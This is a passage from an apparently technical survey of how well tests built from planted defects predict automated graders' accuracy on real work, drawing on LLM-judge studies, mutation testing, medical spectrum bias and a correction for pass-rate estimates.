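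Constructed cases have the same limit. In Hassell and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash caught 48.6% of the maths solutions that Qwen 3.8 Max had damaged, but 67.6% of those that Kimi K3 had damaged. Adding a million more solutions damaged by Qwen would narrow the interval around a figure close to 48.6%, and that interval would exclude the 67.6% found with Kimi. Neither figure measures how well the grader catches real students' mistakes, because language models wrote all the planted ones.

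## Whether constructed tests rank graders as human labels do

Constructed cases can give the wrong detection rate for real work and still help a tester choose between graders. Suppose one bread grader catches 90% of planted omissions and 70% of students' own omissions, while another catches 75% and 55%. The constructed cases overstate both graders' detection rates on students' work, but the better grader still ranks first. Researchers can check whether this holds by ranking the same graders on constructed cases and against human labels, then comparing the rankings.

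### Meta-correlation

*LLM as a Meta-Judge* measures how closely two such rankings match. Each grader $i$ gets two Spearman correlations. The first, $r_i^{\text{hum}}$, compares its scores on real outputs with human scores. The second, $r_i^{\text{syn}}$, compares its scores on damaged texts with the level of damage, with the sign reversed so that a good grader gets a positive number. The meta-correlation is the Spearman correlation between the two lists:

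$$MC = \rho\big((r_1^{\text{hum}},\dots,r_k^{\text{hum}}),\ (r_1^{\text{syn}},\dots,r_k^{\text{syn}})\big).$$

Here is an example with five imaginary bread graders.

| Grader | Correlation with teachers' marks | Correlation with known scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| E | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The constructed cases make every grader look better than it is, but the two rankings differ only in the top two places. A and B are each off by one rank, so the meta-correlation is $1 - 6 \times 2/(5 \times 24) = 0.9$. A tester who relied on the constructed cases would wrongly choose B over A, though this matters little because the two are nearly equal. However, the meta-correlation would also be 0.9 if B's correlation with the teachers' marks were only 0.61, so anyone choosing a single grader should also check how much worse the wrong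 choice would be.

### Results for text metrics

*LLM as a Meta-Judge* ranked text metrics, which are programs that usually score a text by comparing it with a reference. It did not test language models with rubrics. Some metrics, such as BLEU, count the words or letters that the two texts share. Others, such as COMET, are neural networks trained on human ratings. The study covered seven families of metrics in four settings each, for a total of 28.

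Three open language models damaged the reference texts at six levels. For questions and answers, level 0 was a paraphrase and level 1 was slightly less precise. Level 2 left out a detail such as a name or date, level 3 got one detail wrong, and level 4 changed the main subject or object. Level 5 was a fluent but completely false answer. For summaries, the levels set how many of the original facts to keep, from all of them down to none, and the length had to stay within 10% of the original. Each model worked once from instructions alone and once with examples, so every dataset had six damaged versions.

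| Task | Lowest meta-correlation | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about Czech, Slovak and Ukrainian local knowledge | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| News summaries | 0.04 | 0.83 |
| Translation, four language pairs | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Translation, Czech to Ukrainian | 0.79 | 0.95 |

For comparison, two unrelated rankings of 28 metrics would correlate beyond ±0.37 about 5% of the time. The true 5% threshold is probably higher, because settings of the same metric tend to rank close together.

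The best result, 0.96, came from questions in Czech that Qwen 3 had damaged without seeing examples. It supports the weaker claim well, because the constructed texts put two metrics in the right order even though the figures for both were far too low. A version of chrF, which compares sequences of letters, had a correlation of 0.67 with human scores but 0.51 with the damage levels. For a version of BLEU, the figures were 0.34 and 0.03.

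The high values for Czech to Ukrainian are partly an artefact of ROUGE, another family of metrics that counts shared words. Its default version discards most Cyrillic letters, so its four settings came last in both rankings. That alone would produce a meta-correlation of about 0.37 even if the other 24 metrics were in random order. Without ROUGE, the values are still roughly 0.67 to 0.91, well above those for the other language pairs.

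The researchers suggest that metrics for English to Czech are hard to rank because the translation systems are all good. They expected ranking to be easier for the less common languages, where translation quality varies more, but the results were no better. Small differences between the metrics may be a better explanation. For English to Hausa, 24 of the 28 metrics had correlations with human scores between 0.15 and 0.20. Many are practically tied, so no test could be expected to reproduce their exact order.

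That explanation doesn't work for the summaries, where the metrics differed widely. A version of METEOR, which matches words, agreed best with people (0.71), well ahead of a version of BLEURT, a neural metric (0.55). When Llama 3.3 wrote the damaged summaries with examples to follow, BLEURT came first with 0.61 and METEOR got only 0.30. When Qwen 3 wrote them the same way, METEOR was slightly ahead, 0.60 to 0.57. Which metric looked better therefore depended on which model wrote the damaged summaries.

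A tester without human labels can't tell which model to use for this. Qwen 3 produced the highest meta-correlations for questions and summaries but the lowest of all for English-to-Hausa translation. The wording of the instructions mattered less. Across five descriptions of the damage levels for the Czech questions, the meta-correlation had a standard deviation below 0.06 for each model and prompting method.

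### Planted defects in class diagrams

*Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with language models as graders. The graders checked class diagrams, which show the main concepts in a software system, their properties and how they are related. A diagram for a library might have boxes for books and members, joined by a line for loans. Each grader received a diagram and a written description of the system, and listed the diagram's faults.

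The researchers planted 11 kinds of defect, one at a time, in 50 diagrams, which gave 547 faulty diagrams. They tested six graders, made by pairing each of three models with two prompts. A program compared each reported fault with a description of the planted one and counted a detection if the two were similar enough in meaning. On reports checked by hand, 86% of the program's matches were correct, and it found 95% of the true detections.

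The graders detected 82.4% of the defects overall. They found 97.8% of properties that belonged to an unrelated subject but only 62.3% of missing properties. Easy defects can therefore raise the overall rate without showing much about the grader. Delcourt and colleagues suggest reporting easy defects separately.

For the human comparison, the six graders examined ten unaltered diagrams and reported 428 faults. Two people judged whether each reported fault was valid, and a third settled disagreements. The table combines the results by model and by prompt.

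| Model or prompt | Planted defects detected | Reported faults that were valid |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 87.1% | 63.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 86.6% | 35.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 73.4% | 31.6% |
| Detailed prompt | 87.0% | 48.6% |
| Simpler prompt | 77.7% | 26.9% |

The same model and the same prompt did best on both measures. Across the six graders, the two measures had a correlation of 0.62 and agreed on which grader was better in 11 of the 15 pairs. Six graders are too few to support Delcourt and colleagues' description of the correlation as moderate to strong. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.38 to 0.95, and two random orderings of six graders would agree on at least 11 pairs about 14% of the time.

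The human labels were also uncertain. The two annotators gave the same label to only 65% of the reported faults, and agreement was low after allowing for chance (Krippendorff's $\alpha$ = 0.32, where 1 is perfect). More importantly, the annotators judged only the faults that a grader reported, so their labels can't be used to count the real faults it missed. The study compares detection of planted faults with false alarms on real diagrams, and these could rank graders differently even if both were measured perfectly.

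### Graders that complain about everything

GPT-5 mini detected almost as many planted defects as GPT-5.3 Codex, although about two-thirds of the faults it reported on unaltered diagrams were invalid. Delcourt and colleagues point out that a grader can raise its detection rate just by reporting more faults, because one of them may match the planted defect by chance. If each unfounded report independently has a 5% chance of matching, the probability of at least one match in 20 reports is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

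Ghafouri corrects for this by subtracting the rate of false alarms on sound answers. Suppose two graders check whether answers about bread mention gluten. The first reports an omission in 80% of the answers that leave gluten out and in 5% of complete answers, while the second does so in 95% and 60% respectively. The second grader has the higher detection rate, but after the subtraction the first scores 75 points and the second 35.

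The same correction would work for the diagrams. The tester could run each grader on the original diagram and check whether its list of faults already includes one that matches the defect planted in the copy. If the grader reports a missing "Member" class when the class is there, reporting it again after the class has been removed isn't evidence of detection. The tester could also limit all graders to the same number of reported faults, so that none gains an advantage by listing more.

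### Planted and real faults in software

Software researchers have debated for decades whether planted faults can stand in for real ones. In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) concluded that faults generated by rules, called mutants, are similar to real faults. Faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones, so artificial faults can make a test suite look worse as well as better. The real faults all came from one C program of about 6,000 lines. When Namin and Kakarla repeated the comparison on that program in 2011 with a different mutation tool, they found only a weak correlation between detecting mutants and detecting real faults.

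Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) used far more material in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, with 357 real faults from five Java programs and 230,000 mutants. They looked at the tests that developers had added or strengthened to expose each real fault. For 73% of the faults, such a test also caught at least one mutant that the earlier tests had missed. Better rules for making mutants could have covered about another 10%. Small edits could not reproduce the remaining 17%, mostly because the programmer had chosen the wrong algorithm or written code that shouldn't have been there. Similarly, no single deletion can turn a good answer about bread into the answer of a student who thinks that dough rises because its water boils.

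Just and colleagues also found that suites that caught more mutants tended to catch more real faults, and the correlation was usually moderate or strong. In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) objected that this could reflect the size of the suites, since larger suites catch more of both. They drew thousands of random suites from large pools of tests. Most correlations were between 0.35 and 0.75 when the suites varied in size, but fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20 when the suites were the same size.

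Mutants were still useful for finding good suites. Papadakis and colleagues compared the 10% of suites that caught the most mutants with random suites of the same size. For faults where the difference was significant, the top suites improved detection by an average of 11% in the Java programs and 46% in the C programs.

In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) replied that fixing the size was a mistake. Developers write tests to check more of the program's behaviour, not to reach a certain number, and the suite grows as a result. Fixing its size therefore removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

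Their second objection is statistical. A suite either catches a particular real fault or doesn't, and a yes-or-no result can't correlate perfectly with a score that varies continuously. If the score follows a bell curve and a share $p$ of the suites catch the fault, the highest possible correlation is

$$r_{\max} = \frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi p(1-p)}},$$

where $z$ is the point on the standard bell curve that a share $p$ of values exceed. The maximum is 0.80 when half the suites catch the fault but only 0.58 when 90% do. For one fault, 23 of the 6,068 tests in the pool could catch it, so 91% of random suites containing a tenth of the pool did. Many of the low correlations among suites of equal size may therefore reflect this limit. The same caution applies if a tester correlates a continuous score with human pass-or-fail verdicts and nearly all the verdicts are passes.

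The objection about size applies more strongly to graders than to test suites. An extra test should pass when the program is correct, so its main drawback is the time it takes to write and run. An extra unfounded fault in a grader's report is itself an error. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) still describes the share of mutants caught as a contested measure, but points out that suite size can't explain a difference between two runs of the same tests. Limiting graders to equally long lists of faults similarly keeps list length from explaining a difference between them.

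*Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (Luo, Moran and colleagues, 2018) is the software study closest to ranking graders. It compared eight methods of ordering tests so that faults show up early. Testing on mutants overstated the methods' performance by about 20% on average. Removing trivial mutants and those already covered by other mutants turned this into an understatement of about 3%. But on some programs, the order of the eight methods on mutants did not correlate strongly with their order on real faults, and the match also depended on whether the mutants resembled the program's typical faults. A test can therefore estimate average performance closely and still lead to choosing the wrong method.

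*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) analysed almost 15 million mutants and found that developers who used them wrote more and better tests. For past high-priority faults, it also found evidence that an undetected mutant could have alerted developers before the fault was introduced. Planted faults are therefore a good way to find gaps in a test suite or a grader, but these findings don't show that they rank two suites correctly.

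### When to trust the ranking

A large gap between two graders is the best reason to trust their order. If McNemar's test finds no significant difference between them on the constructed cases, the tester should treat them as tied and choose by cost or get human labels. The tester should also repeat the comparison on cases damaged by a second model. In the experiments by Hassell and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, the graders' order mostly stayed the same after such a change, but the summaries in *LLM as a Meta-Judge* show that it can change.

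The planted defects also need to occur in roughly the same proportions as in real work. Suppose grader A catches 95% of false statements and 60% of omissions, while grader B catches 80% of each. On a test with equal numbers of both, B catches 80% of the defects and A catches 77.5%. If three-quarters of the defects in students' work are false statements, A catches more than B, at about 86%. A overtakes B when false statements make up more than about 57% of the defects. Reporting results separately for each type of defect lets users apply their own proportions.

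False alarms should count for more when sound answers are more common. The careful grader has 80% detection and 5% false alarms. A second grader with 95% detection and 12% false alarms has a larger difference between the two rates, 83 points to 75. But if only ten answers in a hundred lack the gluten point, the careful grader makes 6.5 mistakes per hundred answers and the second makes 11.3. If half the answers lack it, the figures are 12.5 and 8.5, and the second grader is better. Even when the ranking is right, both graders may make more mistakes on real answers than calculated here.

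## Why constructed cases can overstate accuracy on real work

School mathematics provides one of the clearest comparisons between artificial and real answers, because the same graders marked solutions by students and by language models.

### Students' solutions and models' solutions

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 224 handwritten exam answers from high school students, 16 for each of 14 problems. Seven language models then wrote 224 solutions to the same problems in the style of a student. Experts marked both sets, which had a similar mix of weak, middling and strong answers. Four automated graders also marked both sets, using a reference solution and a rubric. Each table cell gives the result for students' solutions, then for models' solutions.

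| Grader | Mean squared error | Off by two marks or more | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.96 / 1.24 | 28.7% / 12.8% | 37.7% / 67.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 2.67 / 1.42 | 26.3% / 17.4% | 37.9% / 57.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.28 / 2.55 | 41.1% / 26.9% | 33.9% / 51.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.57 / 7.12 | 48.7% / 43.4% | 25.9% / 37.4% |

Gemini made large errors more than twice as often on the students' work as on the constructed cases. DeepSeek did poorly on both sets, and the difference between its rates of large errors is small enough to be due to chance. Experts could mark the students' answers fairly consistently. When a second expert re-marked 50 of them, the two marks were identical 82% of the time and never differed by two or more.

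An automated grader can notice a mistake and still give the wrong score. In one example, a student made an algebra error in the second line, and the expert gave 2 marks out of 14. Gemini identified the error but gave 11, because the later steps followed sensibly from the wrong formula. Gemini would have passed a test that only checks whether a grader notices the error.

Mao and colleagues suggest that the graders are less accurate on students' reasoning because it is less predictable. They used an embedding model, which turns texts into points so that similar texts lie close together. The models' mistakes clustered more tightly, with an average distance of 0.114 to the nearest neighbours, compared with 0.176 for the students' mistakes. They also had another language model read the mistaken passages and predict each next step. The score was the highest probability it gave to any word or symbol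 in the step that followed. This averaged 0.33 for the models' mistakes and 0.11 for the students'. The explanation is plausible, but a difference between the two sets doesn't prove that the graders misjudged the less predictable answers in particular.

Untidy presentation explains little of the gap. The researchers took 72 student solutions that Gemini had misjudged by at least two marks and rewrote them in a standard format without changing the reasoning. Gemini still misjudged 64 of them by at least two marks. Some of the other eight might have improved without rewriting, since a grader's scores vary between runs. Asking the graders to verify their work or showing them two marked examples from the same problem didn't close the gap either.

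Transcription may explain part of the difference in accuracy. The students' handwriting went through text recognition and correction by a language model, and the models' solutions didn't. Mao and colleagues removed answers with serious transcription faults, but smaller faults may remain.

The experiment also has limited relevance to constructed cases, because experts marked both sets after they were written and nobody planted the models' mistakes. It therefore isolates the effect of who wrote the text, not the effect of fixing the score in advance. It applies most directly to test answers that a language model writes from scratch.

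### Planted defects are often easier to spot

Suppose a grader catches 95% of gross defects and 50% of subtle ones. If 80% of the defects in a test are gross, the grader catches $0.8 \times 95 + 0.2 \times 50 = 86\%$ of all defects. If only 20% of the defects in students' work are gross, it catches 59%. The test figure is higher only because a larger share of the test's defects are gross.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured how much detection depends on the kind of omission. They removed one fact at a time from notes on medical consultations, and a grader compared each note with the transcript. The table shows the results for a grader that listed the facts in the transcript, then looked for each one in the note.

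| What remained of the fact | Notes flagged |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.3% |
| A fragment | 27.9% |
| A full restatement elsewhere | 7.0% |

This grader's detection rate was 37% for the whole set, but it would have been 53% in a test with only complete removals. The bread grader could have the same difficulty if a student never explains what gluten does but mentions "the gluten" in a later sentence. In Fox and colleagues' corrected notes, about a third of the facts appeared more than once, so an edit to one sentence often leaves some or all of the original fact elsewhere in the note. However, an omission is less serious if the fact still appears in full elsewhere, and some users wouldn't want a grader to flag it.

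Fox and colleagues also tried a simpler grader on errors that physicians had labelled in a separate collection of clinical texts. On their own set, this grader scored notes with added or altered content below the originals 94% of the time, counting ties as half. On the physicians' set, the figure was 83%. The grader had no transcript to check against in the second task, which may have been harder for that reason alone.

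A high detection rate can also hide a complete failure on one kind of defect. The hospital benchmark's original grader caught 91% of the faults that Ghafouri planted in agents' records, but it accepted all 38 records in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. Ghafouri then used a rule-based program to examine 587 unaltered runs that the original grader had accepted. The program found nine faulty runs, and in every one the agent had failed to look up a laboratory result. These runs can't be used to estimate the grader's detection rate on real faults, because the grader had accepted all of them. But they show that the kind of fault it never caught in the test also occurs in unaltered runs.

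### Synthetic and natural errors in fact checking

*GO FIGURE* (2020) tested automatic measures of the factual accuracy of model-written summaries by planting errors in summaries. Measures that behaved wrongly on the planted errors, for example by giving higher scores to less accurate summaries, also did so on model-written summaries. The planted errors mostly identified the better measures too. One exception was FEQA, which did well on planted errors in a set of news summaries. On model-written summaries, it came close to that performance only in a different dataset, made up of conversations.

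A year later, *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) compared common kinds of artificial error with the mistakes summarisation models actually made. The two differed, and detectors trained on the artificial errors did poorly on the real ones. Real mistakes also differed so much between two news datasets that artificial errors based on one were unlikely to suit the other.

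Even constructed cases that imitate current mistakes well can go out of date. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) found that accuracy measures generally did worse on summaries from newer models than from older ones. A grader tested on last year's typical mistakes may therefore do worse on this year's.

More recent results are mixed. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to plant unsupported claims in reviews of scientific papers, then trained a detector on the altered reviews. Experts found 20 genuine errors of this kind in 1,161 untouched reviews from another conference, and the detector caught all 20. With so few errors, its true detection rate could still be as low as about 84%, but training on planted errors clearly carried over to real ones. The detector also raised false alarms on 22.1% of the sound material, partly because reviewers had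 quoted exaggerated claims from the papers, which looked like the reviewers' own mistakes.

*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) sorts tests for made-up claims into natural, semi-natural and synthetic. In a semi-natural test, the tester sets up conditions in which a model is likely to go wrong but doesn't choose the error. One such test withholds the passage a model needs to answer a question. The mistakes are genuine, but the conditions make some kinds more common than they are in real work. The tester also has to label the answers afterwards, so these tests lack the known scores that make constructed cases useful.

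### One defect in an otherwise clean answer

Constructed cases often contain only one defect, because that makes the known score easy to calculate, but real work can contain several. Suppose the bread grader has a 70% chance of deducting the right marks for each missing point, independently of the others, and makes no other errors. It will give the right total 70% of the time when one point is missing, but only $0.7^3 \approx 34\%$ of the time when three are missing.

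Several defects in one answer can make the task easier for a grader that only has to flag faulty answers. If it has the same 70% chance of noticing each omission, its chance of noticing at least one of three is $1 - 0.3^3 = 97\%$. Tests in which each faulty answer has a single defect can overstate how accurately a grader marks answers and understate how often it detects bad ones.

Models tend to put too few errors in the essays they write, even when trained on real examples. *Error-Supervised Synthetic Learner Writing for Automated Essay Scoring* (Nguyen, 2026) trained a model on English learners' essays with labelled errors. The model's essays had a similar range of errors to the real ones but generally fewer per hundred words, and the difference tended to be larger at lower proficiency levels. A test made of such essays would include too little of the weak writing that teachers see.

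The sound answers in a test can also have fewer errors than real ones, which makes false alarms look rare. Fox and colleagues checked 98 notes by clinicians against the transcripts before removing any facts. Every note had at least one important discrepancy, and the averages for the two collections were 7.1 and 10.7. The researchers corrected these notes and used them as the sound cases. When any score below 10 counted as an alarm, the grader that listed facts first wrongly flagged only 6.2% of them. On notes from commercial products in which a panel had verified no failure, 44% scored below 10. Some of those notes may contain failures that the panel missed, but the threshold that worked on corrected notes was clearly unsuitable for ordinary ones.

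### Cases that validator models discard

Validator models remove many faulty cases, but they can also discard valid ones that are hard for models.

Suppose a tester plants 200 omissions, 100 plain and 100 subtle. The validator recognises 95 of the plain ones and 50 of the subtle ones, and the tester keeps only these 145, which raises the share of plain omissions from 50% to 66%. A grader that catches 95% of plain and 50% of subtle omissions would have caught 72.5% of the original 200. If its misses are unrelated to the validator's within each group, it catches 79.5% of the 145. If it recognises exactly the same omissions as the validator, it scores 100%.

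Lin and colleagues' process could make a grader look more accurate than it would be on real work. They used a language model to compare each altered sentence with the original, and discarded the alteration if the model classified the meaning as the same. This is a sensible way to remove harmless edits, but it also removes any real error that is too subtle for the model to detect.

When one model writes answers to a target score and a second model checks them, the check is especially likely to remove borderline answers. In the RAND study *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) kept a generated answer only if the second model gave it the score the first had aimed for. If the first model aimed for a 5 and the second gave a 6, they discarded the answer. Teachers disagree about such answers too, so removing them makes the known scores more reliable but leaves out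 many of the hardest grading decisions.

A filter can distort the mix of test cases even when its decisions are right. Fox and colleagues had a panel of models check their edits, and it rejected 44% of the attempts to remove every trace of a fact but only about 25% of the partial removals. The usual reasons were that the fact was still present somewhere or that the note no longer read naturally. Facts that appear in several places are harder to remove completely, so the complete removals that passed may include too few of them. Testers should therefore report how many cases of each type the filter rejected, and have a person read some of the rejected cases.

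### When the writer and the grader share a blind spot

A model can plant only the errors it can identify. Suppose it classifies "the yeast expands in the warmth" as a loose but acceptable description of rising dough. It won't plant this sentence as an error, and a related grader may give a student marks for it. The test then has no case that could reveal the grader's mistake.

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, found that models can overlook their own mistakes even after training on very similar ones. They planted errors in worked multiplication problems and trained small models to announce each error and correct it. Gemma 3 1B recognised 83% of new planted errors, but only 20% of the errors another version of the same model had made on its own.

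Wu and colleagues designed the planted errors to imitate the models' mistakes, and 99% of the wrong steps in a sample from Gemma appeared word for word among 10,000 planted attempts at the same step. The planted and real errors differed mainly in where they occurred. The program planted errors at random places, whereas the model's own came where it was prone to go wrong. For Qwen2.5, another small model, recognition fell much less, from 100% to 78%. Large models that grade from a prompt may behave differently from these specially trained ones, but the experiment shows that planted errors can match the wording of real ones and still be easier to recognize.

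Different graders share only some of their blind spots. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared the mistakes of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. On average, the models' errors overlapped by 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. Some graders treated optional conditions as requirements, while others accepted partial evidence. The overlap could be higher than chance, although the paper calls it surprisingly low. If overlap means the share of two graders' combined errors that both made, two independent graders that are each wrong on 10% of items would overlap by only about 5%.

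### Graders tuned on the test

Developers often rewrite a grader's prompt until it does well on a set of constructed cases. The grader's final accuracy on those cases then overstates its accuracy on new work, because the developer chose the prompt that suited those cases best.

Dev and colleagues tested five grader setups on four benchmarks scored by experts. In one setup, a program searched for the wording that gave the smallest error on answers written by a language model. In another, a program divided the rubric into smaller criteria and used 85 such answers to set each criterion's weight. Both did worse on the benchmarks than a plain rubric in a single prompt. They list overfitting to the generated answers as one reason. Complexity may be another, since a setup that rewrote the rubric without using those answers also did badly.

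Fox and colleagues found an improvement that disappeared on new cases. They had a program rewrite the prompt of a grader that checks facts one by one, and chose the best version using cases from 20 consultations. On those cases, the chosen version distinguished faulty notes from sound ones 5.2 percentage points better than the original prompt did. On cases from 47 other consultations, it did 2.3 points worse than the original. The 5.2-point gain wasn't statistically significant, so the chosen version had probably scored well by chance.

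The new cases exposed this problem because nobody had used them for tuning. But the researchers had built them the same way as the earlier ones, so the new cases couldn't show whether a grader had adapted to that way of building cases. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, Gemma did well on new planted errors but still missed most natural ones.

The loss isn't always so large. *HalluGen* (2025) trained a program to detect false details in computer-restored images, using only planted ones. Results are given as AUC, the probability that the program rates a random faulty image as more suspicious than a random sound one. On new planted errors, the AUC was 0.91 for details that contradicted the input and 0.77 for details that were consistent with it. On the output of real restoration programs, it was 0.73. Testing only on the easier planted errors would have greatly overstated performance on real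 output, but the harder ones gave a fairly close estimate.

### Defects are rarer in use

Test sets often contain about as many faulty answers as sound ones. In use, faulty answers may be rare, and most of the grader's warnings may then be wrong even if its error rates stay the same. Precision is the share of warnings that are right. If a share $\pi$ of the answers is faulty, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \times \text{detection rate}}{\pi \times \text{detection rate} + (1-\pi) \times \text{false alarm rate}}.$$

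Take a grader that detects 90% of faulty answers and correctly passes 90% of sound ones.

| Faulty answers | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 8% |

If 50 of 1,000 answers are faulty, the grader flags 45 of them, along with 95 of the 950 sound ones, so only 45 of its 140 warnings are right. Its overall accuracy is 90% in every row, so accuracy doesn't show how many of the warnings are wrong.

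Such low rates occur in practice. Ghafouri's program found faults in 1.5% of the accepted runs, whereas about two-thirds of the records in the constructed test were faulty. In Lin and colleagues' untouched reviews, the detector caught all 20 genuine errors but also raised about 250 false alarms, assuming that each error was in a different review, so only about 7% of its warnings were right. The detector could still save work if people can check its warnings quickly, but rejecting reviews automatically on that basis would be reckless.

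### Spectrum bias in medicine

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they test a diagnostic method on patients who are clearly ill and volunteers who are clearly healthy. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes these groups as "the sickest of the sick" and the "healthiest of the healthy". The very sick patients make the test look better at finding disease, and the very healthy volunteers make false alarms look rarer than they would be among patients with similar symptoms but a different illness. This is called spectrum bias. Testing an automated grader on grossly damaged answers and unusually clean ones distorts its measured accuracy in the same ways.

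Accuracy can depend on how severe the cases are, even when everything else stays the same. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* discusses a laboratory experiment in which police examiners tried to identify people who had taken drugs. For every drug tested at more than one dose, the examiners were less accurate at the lower dose. The published accuracy figures came from people given three and six times the usual prescription.

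The radiology article also reports how large the bias can be. Lijmer and colleagues reviewed 184 studies of diagnostic tests and found that those with separate groups of patients and controls overestimated the diagnostic odds ratio about threefold. This ratio is the odds of a positive result in ill people divided by the odds in healthy people. A test that is right for 80% of each group has an odds ratio of $4/0.25 = 16$. Tripling the ratio to 48 raises the apparent accuracy only to about 87% in each group, which reduces the apparent error rate from 20% to 13%.

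The size of the bias varies. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* combined the results of nine studies, then repeated the analysis without four that had recruited people with no suspected disease as controls. The results hardly changed. In the remaining five studies, the estimated detection rate was 80%, but its interval ran from 59% to 92%, so a moderate bias could have gone unnoticed.

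A change in the detection rate doesn't always change what a warning means. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) makes its distinction using the likelihood ratio, the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate. If a grader detects 80% of defects in long answers with 8% false alarms, and 60% in short answers with 6% false alarms, the ratio is 10 in both cases. A warning is then equally likely to be correct for long and short answers, provided that defects are equally common in both. In the paper's data on cervical smear tests from 1,781 women, age affected the test's error rates but was not found to affect the ratio.

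Studies that recruit ill and healthy people separately can't measure precision directly, because the researchers decide how many of each to include. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* makes this point about studies that draw both groups from a population of unknown size. Researchers sometimes have little choice but to use separate groups when a condition is rare. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, report using them to study hearing tests for children starting school because hearing loss was so rare. Testers of automated graders use constructed cases for the same reason when a defect is rare in real work.

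### When constructed cases are harder than real work

Constructed cases can also make a grader look worse than it is. A tester may choose difficult cases, as both Li and colleagues and Xi and colleagues did by dropping errors that models found easily. Some of the edits in Hassell and colleagues' maths test may have been too slight to make a solution wrong.

Errors behind a correct final answer can be hard to find whether they are planted or real. In *EngTrace*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) put 60 misstated rules into engineering solutions with correct answers, and four language models flagged at most about a third of them. In a separate set of solutions written by language models, experts marked the flawed steps that led to correct answers. A program that checked the arithmetic and a language model that checked the other steps together found 36% of these flawed steps. The two results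 involve different kinds of error and different checking methods, but they are not evidence that the planted errors were easier to find.

The choice of good answers also matters. If every bread case is a full answer or is missing just one point, the grader has to make fine distinctions every time. In a real class, many answers may be far above or far below the pass mark. The compressed, noisy grader described earlier misorders about a third of neighbouring pairs but almost never confuses the best answers with the worst. It would make fewer pass-or-fail mistakes in such a class than on a test full of answers worth 4 or 6.

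False labels usually lower a good grader's result too, as they did in Ballı's Turkish test. A tester therefore can't correct a result by subtracting a fixed amount for artificial cases. If the planted defects are obvious, the detection rate on real work is probably lower than the measured rate, but if the tester chose them because other graders missed them, it may well be higher.

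## Combining constructed cases with a sample of labelled real work

A tester can measure how much worse a grader does on real work than on constructed cases by having teachers mark a few hundred real student answers and comparing their marks with the grader's. The tester can then use the error rates from those answers to correct the grader's results on the rest.

### From the grader's pass rate to the true one

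Let $\theta$ be the share of answers that truly deserve to pass, and $p$ the share that the grader passes. With a sensitivity of Se, the grader passes a share Se of the good answers. With a specificity of Sp, it also wrongly passes a share $1-\text{Sp}$ of the bad ones. Together these make

$$p = \theta\,\text{Se} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{Sp}) = \theta(\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1) + 1 - \text{Sp}.$$

Subtracting $1-\text{Sp}$ from both sides and dividing by $\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1$ gives the true pass rate:

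$$\theta = \frac{p+\text{Sp}-1}{\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1}.$$

Suppose 600 of 1,000 students' answers deserve to pass, and on real work the bread grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It passes 480 of the good answers and 40 of the bad ones, or 52% of all answers. The correction gives $0.42/0.70 = 60\%$, which is the true share that deserve to pass.

On constructed cases, the same grader might have a sensitivity and specificity of 95%. With these figures, the correction gives $0.47/0.90$, or 52% again. This result matches the raw pass rate because the error rates came from the wrong material, but the tester could easily take it as confirmation that the raw rate was right.

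In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026), Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening. They point out that raw pass rates can be too high or too low. The bread grader's raw pass rate is right only if a third of the answers deserve to pass. It is too low when more deserve to pass and too high when fewer do. Raw rates also understate improvements. If the true pass rate rises from 60% to 70%, the grader's raw rate rises only from 52% to 59%.

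The denominator, $\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1$, is called Youden's $J$. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers at the same rate. No correction is possible when it is 0.

### How many labels, and of which kind

Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates, so the interval around the corrected rate has to include their uncertainty. With $n$ graded answers, $m_1$ labelled answers that deserve to pass and $m_0$ that deserve to fail, Lee and colleagues start from the variance

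$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2\,\text{Sp}(1-\text{Sp})}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2\,\text{Se}(1-\text{Se})}{m_1}\right].$$

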